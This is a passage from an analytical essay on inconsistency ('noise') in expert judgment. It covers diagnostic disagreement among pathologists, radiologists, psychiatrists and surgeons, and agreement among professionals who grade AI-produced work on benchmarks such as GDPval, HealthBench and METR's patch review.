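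The study can't show which group was right about that boundary. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the participants' do. Ordinary pathologists may miss a lot of atypia, or specialists may overdiagnose it. Following the patients wouldn't easily settle this, because a biopsy may remove the abnormal tissue, and treatment changes the course of the disease.

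The researchers checked how much their results depended on the panel. In 17 cases, the experts had disagreed at first and then settled on a diagnosis other than the one participants gave most often. Using the participants' most common diagnosis instead, or leaving these cases out, made little difference. The 17 cases were only 7% of the total, so even if agreement on all of them had risen from zero to 100%, the overall rate would have reached only about 82%. However, the check didn't cover cases in which the experts had been unanimous and most participants disagreed with them.

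### Pathologists' objections

Pathologists were hostile to the study. David Dabbs, chief of pathology at Magee-Women's Hospital in Pittsburgh, told Halasey that it didn't remotely reflect real practice, in which pathologists can examine more slides and order special stains (*A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*). Elmore and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they used one slide per case so that more people would take part. The panel picked the slide that best represented its diagnosis, so the slides weren't badly chosen. Still, extra slides and stains would probably have settled some of the disagreements.

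Another complaint was that some disagreements make no difference to treatment. Kenneth Bloom, a pathologist and medical executive, told Titus (2015) that the choice between atypia and low-grade DCIS doesn't matter if the woman will have the same operation either way. Dabbs added that an unsure pathologist may deliberately choose atypia, knowing that a surgeon will then remove the whole area, which allows a fuller examination.

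Of the 1,706 readings that differed from the panel's, 919 (54%) were on the boundary between benign tissue and atypia, where the diagnosis can decide whether a woman has further surgery or closer monitoring at all. Another 499 (29%) were on the boundary between atypia and DCIS.

Critics also objected that the test contained too many hard cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases, compared with 4–10% of real breast biopsies. About three-quarters of the participants who answered a follow-up question said they often or always saw cases like these. But the 75.3% figure depends on the mix of cases. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports a later estimate that, with the mix seen in ordinary practice, a panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses made from a single slide. The remaining 7.7% would still be more than 120,000 American biopsies a year.

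The new mix made diagnoses of atypia look even less reliable. The panel would confirm only about 38% of them and consider 54% too serious. In the test, pathologists had been more likely to under-read atypia than over-read it. But they had also called about 10% of the benign slides atypia, and benign biopsies are so much more common in practice that these mistakes outnumber the correct diagnoses of atypia. A woman who receives a diagnosis of atypia therefore has good reason to ask for a second opinion.

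Eric Walk, chief medical officer of Roche Diagnostics, objected that so few of the participants were breast specialists. But a study of ordinary practice needs the pathologists who ordinarily read the slides. The 27 participants with specialist training or a reputation for expertise agreed with the panel 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

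Dabbs also complained that the researchers ignored rules for reaching consensus that had come out of the panel's own work, which *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology* (Allison, Reisch and colleagues, 2014) describes. Giving the participants those rules might well have improved agreement, but the study would then have tested a remedy instead of measuring existing noise.

### What second opinions would change

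Several critics said that pathologists know when a case is difficult and show it to a colleague. The data partly support this. Participants agreed with the panel on 63% of the readings for which they would have wanted a second opinion, compared with 82% of the others. But they wanted no second opinion on far more readings, so those readings still accounted for nearly half of all disagreements with the panel (about 800 of 1,700).

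Elmore and colleagues used the same 6,900 readings to estimate the effect of second opinions. For each slide, they formed every possible ordered group of three pathologists who had read it, more than 5 million groups in all. If the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third pathologist's reading broke the tie, and if all three differed, the researchers used the middle diagnosis.

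| Slides that get a second opinion | Final diagnoses that differ from the panel's |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Those first read as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those where the pathologist wants one or the laboratory requires it | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |
| All, with only high-volume pathologists | 14.3% |

High-volume pathologists were those who read at least ten breast cases a week. They would have differed from the panel 21.5% of the time without second opinions, so most of the improvement in the last row comes from having more than one reader.

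About two-thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of these policies require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Those second opinions add almost nothing to overall agreement, because pathologists rarely disagree about invasive cancer, though they may be sensible given what is at stake for the patient. Getting a second opinion on every slide first read as atypia or worse would improve agreement more, and would cut the over-reading of benign slides from 12.9% to 6.0%.

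Second opinions for all slides also raised agreement between two final diagnoses of the same case from 70.4% to 79.3%. Second opinions were less effective at correcting errors that many pathologists share. Over-reading fell by about two-fifths, from 9.9% to 6.0%, but under-reading fell by less than a fifth, from 14.8% to 12.1%. If most pathologists call a slide benign but the panel calls it atypia, a second pathologist will usually agree with the first.

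Under every strategy, more than a third of atypia slides received a different diagnosis from the panel's. Even this result overstates agreement with the panel. All three pathologists gave different diagnoses on 12% of these slides, and the tie-break rule was to take the middle one, which was almost always atypia, the panel's answer.

The simulation assumes that the second pathologist doesn't know the first one's diagnosis. In a survey by the same group, about half of pathologists said they usually hide their diagnosis when they ask for another opinion. The others may get a less independent answer, as happened when the São Paulo appeal judges voted in sequence. But real colleagues can also discuss a case and order more tests, which the simulation left out.

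Second opinions produced a similar gain in *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, a Chinese study of the stains that help doctors choose a treatment for breast cancer. They raised agreement with the reference scores from 81% to 91%.

### Skin biopsies

Joann Elmore, who led the breast research, once had a skin biopsy that received three different interpretations, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. This inspired her, Barnhill and colleagues to run a parallel study of moles and melanomas, *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017). In ten states, 187 pathologists each read 48 of 240 cases, again with one slide per case and a panel of three experts. The pathologists together used an average of ten different terms for the same slide, so the researchers grouped the terms into five classes by the treatment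 each would require.

| Class | Example | Agreement with panel | Two pathologists agree | Same pathologist agrees months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 71% | 77% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| III | Melanoma in situ (confined to the top layer of skin) | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| IV | Early invasive melanoma | 43% | 46% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 77% | 83% |

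(The first column of percentages goes by the panel's diagnosis, the other two by a pathologist's first reading.)

As with breast tissue, the pathologists did best at the two ends of the scale. But agreement was lower overall, and it was poor even for early invasive melanoma, which is usually treated by cutting out at least a centimetre of skin around the tumour. After adjusting for the mix of cases in ordinary practice, the researchers estimated that a panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses, about ten percentage points less than for breast biopsies. The panel would move 16% of the patients diagnosed with invasive melanoma down to class I or II.

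The researchers also tried two other standards: the most common diagnosis among the 74 participants with specialist training in skin pathology, and the most common diagnosis among all participants. The results changed somewhat, but more than 40% of the readings in each of the three middle classes still differed from the standard. The pathologists disagreed with one another so much that no standard could have produced high agreement in these classes.

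A study of real patients also found frequent disagreement. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, specialists at a melanoma centre reviewed 121 cases along with the patients' clinical findings, and their diagnosis differed from the original in 56% of them. They changed five benign diagnoses to melanoma. A referral centre probably sees harder cases than most laboratories, so the 56% isn't an estimate for skin biopsies in general.

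### The same pathologist, months later

Unlike the audits of judges and underwriters, both biopsy projects measured occasion noise. In the skin study, 118 pathologists read the same slides again at least eight months later, in a new order and without knowing they had seen them before. They assigned a slide the same class as before only 67% of the time.

In the breast project, 49 pathologists read their 60 slides again after at least nine months. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of the slides they had first called invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), 84% for benign tissue, and 53% for atypia. Two different pathologists agreed only a little less often, at 89% for invasive cancer, 79% for DCIS, 77% for benign tissue, and 43% for atypia.

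These figures let us estimate how much of the disagreement is occasion noise. In the skin study, two pathologists disagreed about 45% of the time, and one pathologist disagreed with their own earlier reading 33% of the time. The second figure would be zero if each pathologist always read a given slide the same way, and 45% if pathologists had no lasting differences from one another. The ratio, 33/45, suggests that occasion noise makes up nearly three-quarters of the total. This estimate treats the chance of disagreement as the equivalent, for categories, of squared system noise. The breast figures give a similar result.

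That is a much larger share than in the 1979 survey of federal judges, where occasion noise from one case to the next could account for little more than a third of squared system noise. One reason may be that a diagnosis has to fall into a category. A pathologist whose view of a borderline slide shifts slightly may switch from atypia to benign, while a judge whose view of a crime shifts slightly may add only a few months to the sentence. Some pathologists may also have changed their minds for good reasons over eight or nine months, and the studies would still count those changes as inconsistency.

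If most of the disagreement is occasion noise, choosing better pathologists or correcting habitually severe ones can remove only a small part of it. A second reading should help even if it comes from the same pathologist, provided they have forgotten the first. A colleague's reading is better still, because it also averages out stable differences between people and doesn't require waiting several months.

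Occasion noise is much lower in some other tasks. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a worldwide programme that trained 751 pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells carrying PD-L1, a protein doctors test for when deciding whether to use immunotherapy. When the pathologists scored the same samples on two different days, they gave the same answer 95.9% of the time on whether the share reached 1%, and 91.4% of the time on whether it reached 50%. They had just been trained and may have remembered some of the samples. Each question also had only two possible answers, instead of four or five.

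## Clinicians judging the same scans, vignettes and patients

Pathologists mostly judge what they see on a slide. Many other doctors have to combine images with test results, symptoms and what the patient tells them, which gives them more to disagree about.

### Mammograms and the threshold for a biopsy

Reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is much like reading a slide. For *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996) randomly sampled 50 accredited American mammography centres and gave 108 of their radiologists the same 79 mammograms. They knew from biopsies or two years of follow-up which women had cancer, so they could score the readings without an expert panel.

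The radiologists' sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom they recommended for a biopsy, varied by at least 40 percentage points from the lowest radiologist to the highest. Their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they did not recommend for one, varied by at least 45 points.

The radiologists differed less in how well they could tell the two groups of women apart. Beam and colleagues measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a radiologist finds a randomly chosen cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy breast. Guessing gives 50%. This chance varied by up to 11 percentage points between radiologists. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about how suspicious a mammogram has to look before the woman needs a biopsy, which is a form of level noise.

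The threshold can matter a lot. Suppose two radiologists both have an area of 85%, and their suspicions follow bell curves. One recommends biopsies readily, catching 90% of cancers and sending 43% of healthy women for a biopsy. The other is more reluctant, catching 50% of cancers and sending only 7% of healthy women. They are equally good at reading mammograms, but the first is much more likely to catch a woman's cancer.

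But the gap between the highest and lowest detection rates exaggerates the lasting differences between radiologists. If 40 of the 79 women had cancer and every radiologist had the same 80% chance of spotting each one, luck alone would typically put the highest and lowest rates among 108 radiologists about 30 percentage points apart.

Nobody in this study disagreed about the definition of breast cancer, but that definition doesn't specify how much suspicion justifies a biopsy. Accreditation didn't address the problem either because, as Beam and colleagues noted, it covered the quality of equipment and images but not the accuracy of the readings.

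Disagreement is also common in real screening. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers the English screening programme, where two readers assess each woman's mammograms. At 86,287 first appointments, the two readers agreed 93.6% of the time on whether to call the woman back for more tests (kappa 0.62). In most of the cases where they agreed, neither wanted to call her back. At least one reader wanted to call back 10,721 women, and both did for 5,179 of them (48%).

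### Sepsis on paper

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and no single test can show whether a patient has it. The definitions used until 2016 had several grades. In "severe sepsis" the infection had impaired an organ, and in "septic shock" it had caused dangerously low blood pressure.

For *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) sent a survey of five vignettes to American intensive care doctors, and 94 of them, about one in six, completed it. For each vignette, the doctors could choose sepsis, severe sepsis, septic shock, inflammation without infection, or none of these. Each vignette described the whole hospital stay, so the doctors didn't have to guess how the illness would develop.

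| Case | Patient | Doctors who chose severe sepsis or septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| A | Suspected pneumonia and past heart failure, now in shock and unable to breathe adequately | 49% |
| B | Kidney infection with sudden loss of kidney function | 49% |
| C | Inflamed bowel, diarrhoea and low blood pressure | 36% |
| D | Severe flare-up of chronic lung disease, on a ventilator | 31% |
| E | Bacteria in the blood, shock, failure of several organs, death | 99% |

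For Case A, 34% of the doctors chose septic shock, 15% severe sepsis, 5% sepsis, 16% inflammation without infection and 30% none of these.

Kappa for the five-way choice was 0.29, but it fell to 0.11 without Case E, which Rhee and colleagues had included to check that the doctors were paying attention. On the simpler question in the table, kappa was 0.23 with Case E and only about 0.02 without it, as calculated from the published counts.

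A kappa near zero means the doctors' answers barely distinguished the other four cases from one another. Doctors on a real ward could still do better than chance, because some real patients clearly have sepsis and others clearly don't. Choosing four borderline cases almost guarantees a low kappa. But the doctors rated the vignettes very or extremely realistic 74% of the time, so borderline cases are probably common.

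Unlike the radiologists, the doctors did not seem to differ much in their general threshold. The number of cases each doctor put in the two severe categories had a variance of 1.15, compared with the 0.95 expected if each doctor's answers to different vignettes were unrelated. By this rough estimate, level noise accounted for less than a tenth of squared system noise, so correcting the doctors who diagnose sepsis most readily would achieve little.

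The doctors also knew the written definition. Only one of the 172 explanations for rejecting severe sepsis and septic shock showed a misunderstanding of it. But to apply it, they also had to judge whether the patient had an infection, whether an organ was failing, and whether the infection was the cause. In Case A the doctors mostly disagreed about the infection. In Case B many thought the kidney injury was too mild to count, since it improved with fluids and antibiotics. The 45 doctors who felt strongly confident about using the definitions agreed no better than the rest, with a kappa of 0.28.

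People can apply a definition more consistently when they practise using it together. Rhee and colleagues cite studies with kappas of 0.6 to 0.8 in which reviewers trained on shared cases, extracted information from patients' records in a standard way and worked through their disagreements. Some of that agreement comes from working through disagreements, so the kappas overstate how closely two trained doctors would agree independently. The new 2016 definition still leaves doctors to decide whether there is an infection and whether it caused the organ failure.

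### Two interviews with the same patient

Psychiatrists depend even more on judgment, because most of their evidence is what the patient says and does. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists criteria for each disorder. Before publishing the fifth edition, the association tested how often two clinicians using the new criteria reached the same diagnosis.

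*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke and colleagues, 2013) reports on 279 clinicians who assessed 2,246 patients at 11 centres. More than 86% of the patients had two interviews, with different clinicians, between four hours and two weeks apart. Neither clinician knew the patient's earlier diagnoses. Each interviewed the patient in their usual way, then went through the criteria on a computerised checklist.

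Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report the kappas. They are easier to interpret as the chance that a second clinician makes the same diagnosis. If P is the share of patients who receive a diagnosis, then:

chance of a second diagnosis after a first = kappa + P × (1 − kappa)

If the first clinician did not make the diagnosis, the chance that the second does is P × (1 − kappa). The last two columns below apply these formulas to the average share of patients with each diagnosis at the adult centres that tested it.

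| Diagnosis | Kappa | Second clinician diagnoses it if the first did | Second clinician diagnoses it if the first did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 0.28 | 50% | 22% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 36% | 16% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 82% | 15% |

The anxiety figure comes from one centre and is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.36.

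Having two clinicians interview a patient separately adds variation that giving them the same file would not. A patient may mention panic attacks to only one clinician, perhaps because the other didn't ask. The patient may also feel better or worse by the second interview. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* adds that patients may remember the first interview and try to match their earlier answers, or deliberately answer differently.

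The kappas therefore reflect both noise between clinicians and differences in what each clinician heard. Both affect patients, so the combined figure is the right one for judging how dependable a diagnosis is in practice. It is less useful for deciding how to improve diagnosis. The trials had no group in which two clinicians watched the same interview, which would have helped to separate the two sources of disagreement.

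Regier and colleagues offer another explanation for the low kappas, which is that many patients met the criteria for several disorders. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression and anxiety, while another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, they agree about PTSD and disagree about the other two.

The written criteria didn't guarantee agreement. Those for depression had not changed since the previous edition, and the proposed changes for generalised anxiety made little difference to its kappa. Agreement also varied widely between sites using the same criteria. For bipolar I disorder, which involves episodes of mania, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. The PTSD result came from two centres with veterans' hospitals, where more than 40% of patients had the disorder, and it may not hold elsewhere. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione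 and Scarpazza, 2025) pooled 93 studies of various designs and found a kappa of 0.60 for PTSD and 0.65 for anxiety disorders.

Standard questions may improve agreement more than standard definitions do. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 46 studies in which interviewers followed a standardised format. The pooled kappa between repeated interviews was 0.69, although results varied widely between studies.

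### Over a thousand doctors and nine written cases

Doctors also disagree about psychiatric diagnoses when they read the same written case instead of interviewing the patient. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine written cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses, which the researchers then combined into broader groups. Two doctors with the same case agreed about 55% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that allows for doctors seeing different cases, was 0.48. It was 0.50 for qualified psychiatrists and 0.45 for trainees, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

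Almost all the doctors recognised the typical cases, with 94% diagnosing bipolar disorder in one and 92% diagnosing obsessive-compulsive disorder in another. But in a case written to show schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia, so two doctors picked at random would agree only about three times in ten. The international criteria they used rank schizophrenia above obsessive-compulsive disorder when a patient has symptoms of both. Many doctors seem to have given more weight to the obsessions, and the instructions didn't ask them to go through the criteria one by one.

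Boberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects systematic differences in interpretation, not random error. Even if so, systematic differences between doctors still count as noise. The researchers also suggest that agreement is probably lower in ordinary practice than in their study. This is less certain, because four of the nine cases involved schizophrenia or a related disorder, and those cases caused most of the disagreement.

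### How high should kappa be?

Whether these results are acceptable depends partly on whose labels one uses. Regier and colleagues call a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and one of 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". Rhee and colleagues call everything below 0.40 "poor". Boberg and colleagues report that in the 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory.

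Before the results of the DSM-5 trials came out, their planners proposed that kappas between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable. A critic in Psychiatric Times replied that this would take psychiatry back more than 30 years, to before the third edition introduced explicit criteria, and that such poor agreement makes meaningful research impossible. Boberg and colleagues give the kappas from the third edition's trials as 0.81 for schizophrenia and 0.72 for anxiety disorders, compared with 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.20 for generalised anxiety in the DSM-5 trials.

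Regier and colleagues argue that the earlier trials were easier. For about a third of the patients in the third edition's trials, both clinicians rated the same interview, and many diagnoses had fewer than six patients. The fourth edition's trials used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians. The planners also pointed to low kappas elsewhere in medicine, such as 0.36 to 0.60 for detecting anaemia by looking inside the eyelid. Critics answered that a few such studies don't set a standard, and that one of them, on children's skin infections, had called kappas of about 0.4 poor.

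The defenders are right that the old and new figures aren't comparable, but this is a reason to trust the old figures less. It doesn't make 0.28 adequate for depression, and neither does low agreement in other branches of medicine. A 50% chance that a second clinician would repeat a diagnosis of depression may be tolerable if the diagnosis only prompts a longer assessment, but it is much harder to defend if the diagnosis alone determines the treatment.

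### From diagnoses to treatment plans

Studies of doctors' treatment recommendations give little support to the idea that doctors who disagree about a diagnosis might still recommend the same treatment. Some pathologists made this argument about breast biopsies.

*The sarcoma ring trial* (2025) gave five common cases of soft-tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat, to 21 specialist centres in German-speaking countries. Agreement on treatment was low between centres but very high within each one. The paper also describes an earlier British study by Tirotta and colleagues, in which 12 centres planned treatment for 21 patients with sarcomas at the back of the abdomen. For 11 of them, some centres recommended surgery aimed at a cure and others only palliative care.

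A hospital that audited only its own sarcoma specialists would find very little noise, even though its patients might get a different plan at another hospital. Colleagues who regularly discuss patients together may have developed a shared approach, though the federal judges who met in sentencing councils did not.

Surgeons asked individually about a yes-or-no decision also disagree. *Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries*, a review of research on a common type of pelvic fracture, describes a study in which Beckmann and colleagues showed 111 surgeons X-rays and CT scans of 27 patients. The surgeons' agreement on whether to operate had a kappa of 0.39. At least 93% of them would have operated in four cases and fewer than 9% in five, so most of the disagreement was about the other 18. The surgeons in Rutkow's study showed a similar pattern. Dlugos and colleagues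 report that more than 95% of them agreed in eight of the nine control cases, a much higher level of agreement than in the test cases.

Some disagreement about treatment comes from gaps in the written case. In *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced* (2025), 52 Danish specialists considered 15 difficult cases in their usual hospital teams. The teams agreed on the stage of the cancer in ten cases, but in seven of those they disagreed on the aim of treatment, the treatment itself or both. The main reason was that the written cases included too little information about how well the patient could manage everyday activities, which helps determine whether someone can tolerate aggressive treatment. A real team could find this out by examining the patient.

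## How far experts agree when they grade AI-produced work

Since 2025, AI developers and researchers have paid lawyers, doctors and other professionals to grade AI-produced work. In some of these grading studies, several experts graded the same item, so the studies are also small noise audits, though few of the organisers intended this.

### GDPval and the 71% figure

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI systems on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and industrial engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and produced a deliverable for each. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

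For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared AI deliverables with the human one. Each grader saw the request, any reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables without a rubric and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and three graders separately judged each AI deliverable.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, but this isn't the share of pairs who gave the same verdict. They scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. Then they calculated:

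agreement = 1 − the gap between the two scores

Two graders who chose opposite winners count as 0% agreement, while a grader who called a tie and one who picked a winner count as 50%. An agreement score of 70.8% therefore means that between 41.6% and 70.8% of pairs gave the same verdict. The share would be 70.8% if nobody ever called a tie, with the other 29.2% of pairs giving opposite verdicts, and 41.6% if every disagreement involved a tie.

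Chance agreement is also high on this measure. Two graders who chose between win and loss by coin toss would score 50%, and two who picked at random from win, tie and loss would score 56%. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't calculate kappa because their scores are ordered, not simple categories. But a weighted version of kappa handles ordered scores, and it would probably have been between 0.3 and 0.4.

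The 70.8% agreement rate also averages over strong and weak AI systems. GPT-4o, the weakest, beat the human deliverable only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, if two graders each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time, they would agree on 78% of comparisons without reading anything. Graders agreed most about the least capable systems, so they must have agreed less than 70.8% of the time about the best ones. Agreement may well be lower on newer systems, whose work is closer to a professional's.

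The graders may also have shared some errors. OpenAI's systems used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself, so graders could often have guessed which deliverable came from an AI. If most of them marked it down because an AI made it, they would have agreed with each other more but graded less accurately.

In a separate check, OpenAI showed other experts a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked how bad its work was. In 23% of their ratings, the experts said GPT-5's work was better. Because the question assumed GPT-5 had lost, a fresh comparison might have produced more reversals.

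### Physicians and the HealthBench criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, breaks the grading of medical answers into small questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might be that the answer refers the user to emergency care.

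To check the grading, physicians judged whether AI answers met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgments as a noise audit. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians judged the answer.

The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was highest, at 30.0%, for criteria about asking the user for missing information and lowest, at 19.2%, for criteria about expressing the right amount of uncertainty. It was 25.8% for emergency referrals, and the other four groups of criteria fell within the same range. Since physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, which makes kappa about 0.36. That is between the DSM-5 trials' kappas for depression and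 post-traumatic stress disorder, and much closer to the one for depression.

Level noise, meaning differences in how generous the physicians were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for another 15.8% of the variation.

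Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% of the variance as pattern noise and occasion noise. That overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the individual answer, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers. The disagreement rate gives a better estimate. When judgments are scored 1 or 0, the variance between people judging the same case is half the chance that two of them disagree, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so noise makes up about 62% of it, with 2 points from level noise and 60 from pattern and occasion noise. The other 22 points of the 81.8% are differences between answers. No physician judged the same case twice, so the 60 points can't be divided between pattern noise and occasion noise.

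Missing information seems to cause some of the disagreement, as it did among the Danish cancer teams. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better questions would leave most of it.

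The physicians' check also covers only a minority of the criteria in use. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries. It used 41,180 criteria, 85% of which each applied to only one conversation. The check did not test how much physicians agree on these single-conversation criteria.

Overall ratings of medical answers are no more consistent. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians scored answers to diabetes patients' questions without knowing whether a chatbot or a clinician had written them. The intraclass correlation for a single clinician's overall score was 0.27. For clinical accuracy, which seems the most objective quality they rated, it was 0.09.

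### Freelance projects and research reports

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI systems on freelance projects. Three evaluators independently judged each deliverable, instructed to take the view of a reasonable client. They agreed 94.4% of the time on whether it was acceptable. Chance alone could produce agreement about this high, because AI systems in 2025 failed nearly all such projects. If 3% of deliverables pass, two people who each pass 3% of them at random will agree 94% of the time.

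The evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing the better one or a tie. They gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and opposite verdicts 5.9% of the time. If both figures are shares of pairs of evaluators, then in the other 37.2% of pairs one evaluator chose a tie and the other didn't. GDPval's formula counts these pairs as half agreement, so it would give an agreement rate of 56.9 + 37.2/2 = 75.5% rather than 56.9%. The evaluators had at most 30 minutes for each comparison, less than half the time GDPval's graders typically took.

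Agreement between people who grade AI-written research reports varies widely across studies. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts who applied the same criteria to the same reports agreed on 55.0% of their labels. Each expert seemed to have their own idea of a good report, and they weighted the same qualities differently. *DEER* (2025), which also uses written criteria for expert reports, found a correlation of 0.81 between human graders and 79% agreement about which of two reports was better.

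These two results don't necessarily conflict, because *DEER*'s correlation would be high if its reports differed widely in quality. By contrast, the AI analyses of lung cancer data that two experts rated in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) were similar in quality, and the intraclass correlation was −0.15, effectively zero. The experts' scores for the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, while the average scores of the two AI setups the study was meant to compare differed by only 0.39 points.

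### Legal work

For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys marked 45 AI answers to legal research questions against the same rubric, which had 341 yes-or-no items in all. Their kappa was 0.64, based on 83.4% agreement, but it is unclear whose marks were being compared. *Legal Research Bench* describes the 83.4% as agreement between an attorney and the majority of the three, while *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, lists the kappa as agreement between one attorney and another.

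If 83.4% is how often each attorney agreed with the majority, the three were split on half of the items, and any two of them agreed on only 67%. If it is instead how often any two attorneys agreed, the three were split on only a quarter of the items, and each agreed with the majority 92% of the time.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics help experts grade AI work. A language model produced work at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Practising attorneys then either scored the work with a rubric or chose the better of two pieces. The comparisons put the three levels in almost exactly the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, while the correlation for the rubric scores was only 0.15.

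The attorneys favoured the piece that was meant to be better in only 67% of individual comparisons. But they made 1,530 comparisons, or 51 per task. If these were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of levels, each pair got 17 votes. A majority of 17 people who are each right 67% of the time is right about 93% of the time.

Two things may have made the rubrics look worse than they are. The researchers set the intended order by asking the model for better or worse work, so an attorney who disagreed with that order was not necessarily wrong. They also took the rubrics from an existing test, and a rubric that checks whether an answer covers certain points may miss what made one version worse. *SoK* gives the reliability of the attorneys' rubric scores as 0.44, so the attorneys agreed with one another to some extent even when their scores didn't match the intended order.

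*BenGER* (2026) had reviewers mark solutions to German legal cases without knowing which were written by people and which by AI systems. According to *SoK*, there were three reviewers, and they had a marking scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average. With three marks per solution, the average gap between two reviewers is two-thirds of that, or about 16 points. Going by a conversion given elsewhere in the study, a 16-point gap is about four points on the German law-exam scale, which runs from 0 to 18 and has a pass mark of 4. The intraclass correlation was still 0.63 for one reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three, presumably because the solutions ranged from very weak to very good.

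Marking rules help examiners agree only on the points the rules cover. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three trained Thai bar examiners the same 15 exam answers, with the official marking rules and a model answer. The rules were clear for ten of the answers, and the examiners gave these similar marks. The other five answers reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive citation to a statute, and the rules didn't cover this omission. Two examiners gave those answers 6 to 8 marks, and the third gave them 1 or 2. This is pattern noise with a known cause, and adding one sentence to the rules would probably remove it.

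### Software and comments on scientific papers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four software maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Maintainers decide which patches, or proposed code changes, enter a project. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

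The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. With so few patches, the true figure could be from about 55% to 81%. Some of the rejections may reflect changes in a project's standards since the original decision, or things the first reviewer knew that the patch alone doesn't show, rather than noise. Still, the result suggests that one maintainer's rejection isn't proof of bad code.

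METR corrects for this by dividing each AI system's approval rate by 68%, so a system with 34% of its patches approved gets a score of 50%. The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never approve a bad patch. It also doesn't measure how often two maintainers would agree about the same AI patch. The four maintainers came from three projects, so at least two of the projects had only one reviewer.

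In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual comments from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. For 27 of the papers, two scientists assessed the same comments, 908 in total, by answering set questions about each one.

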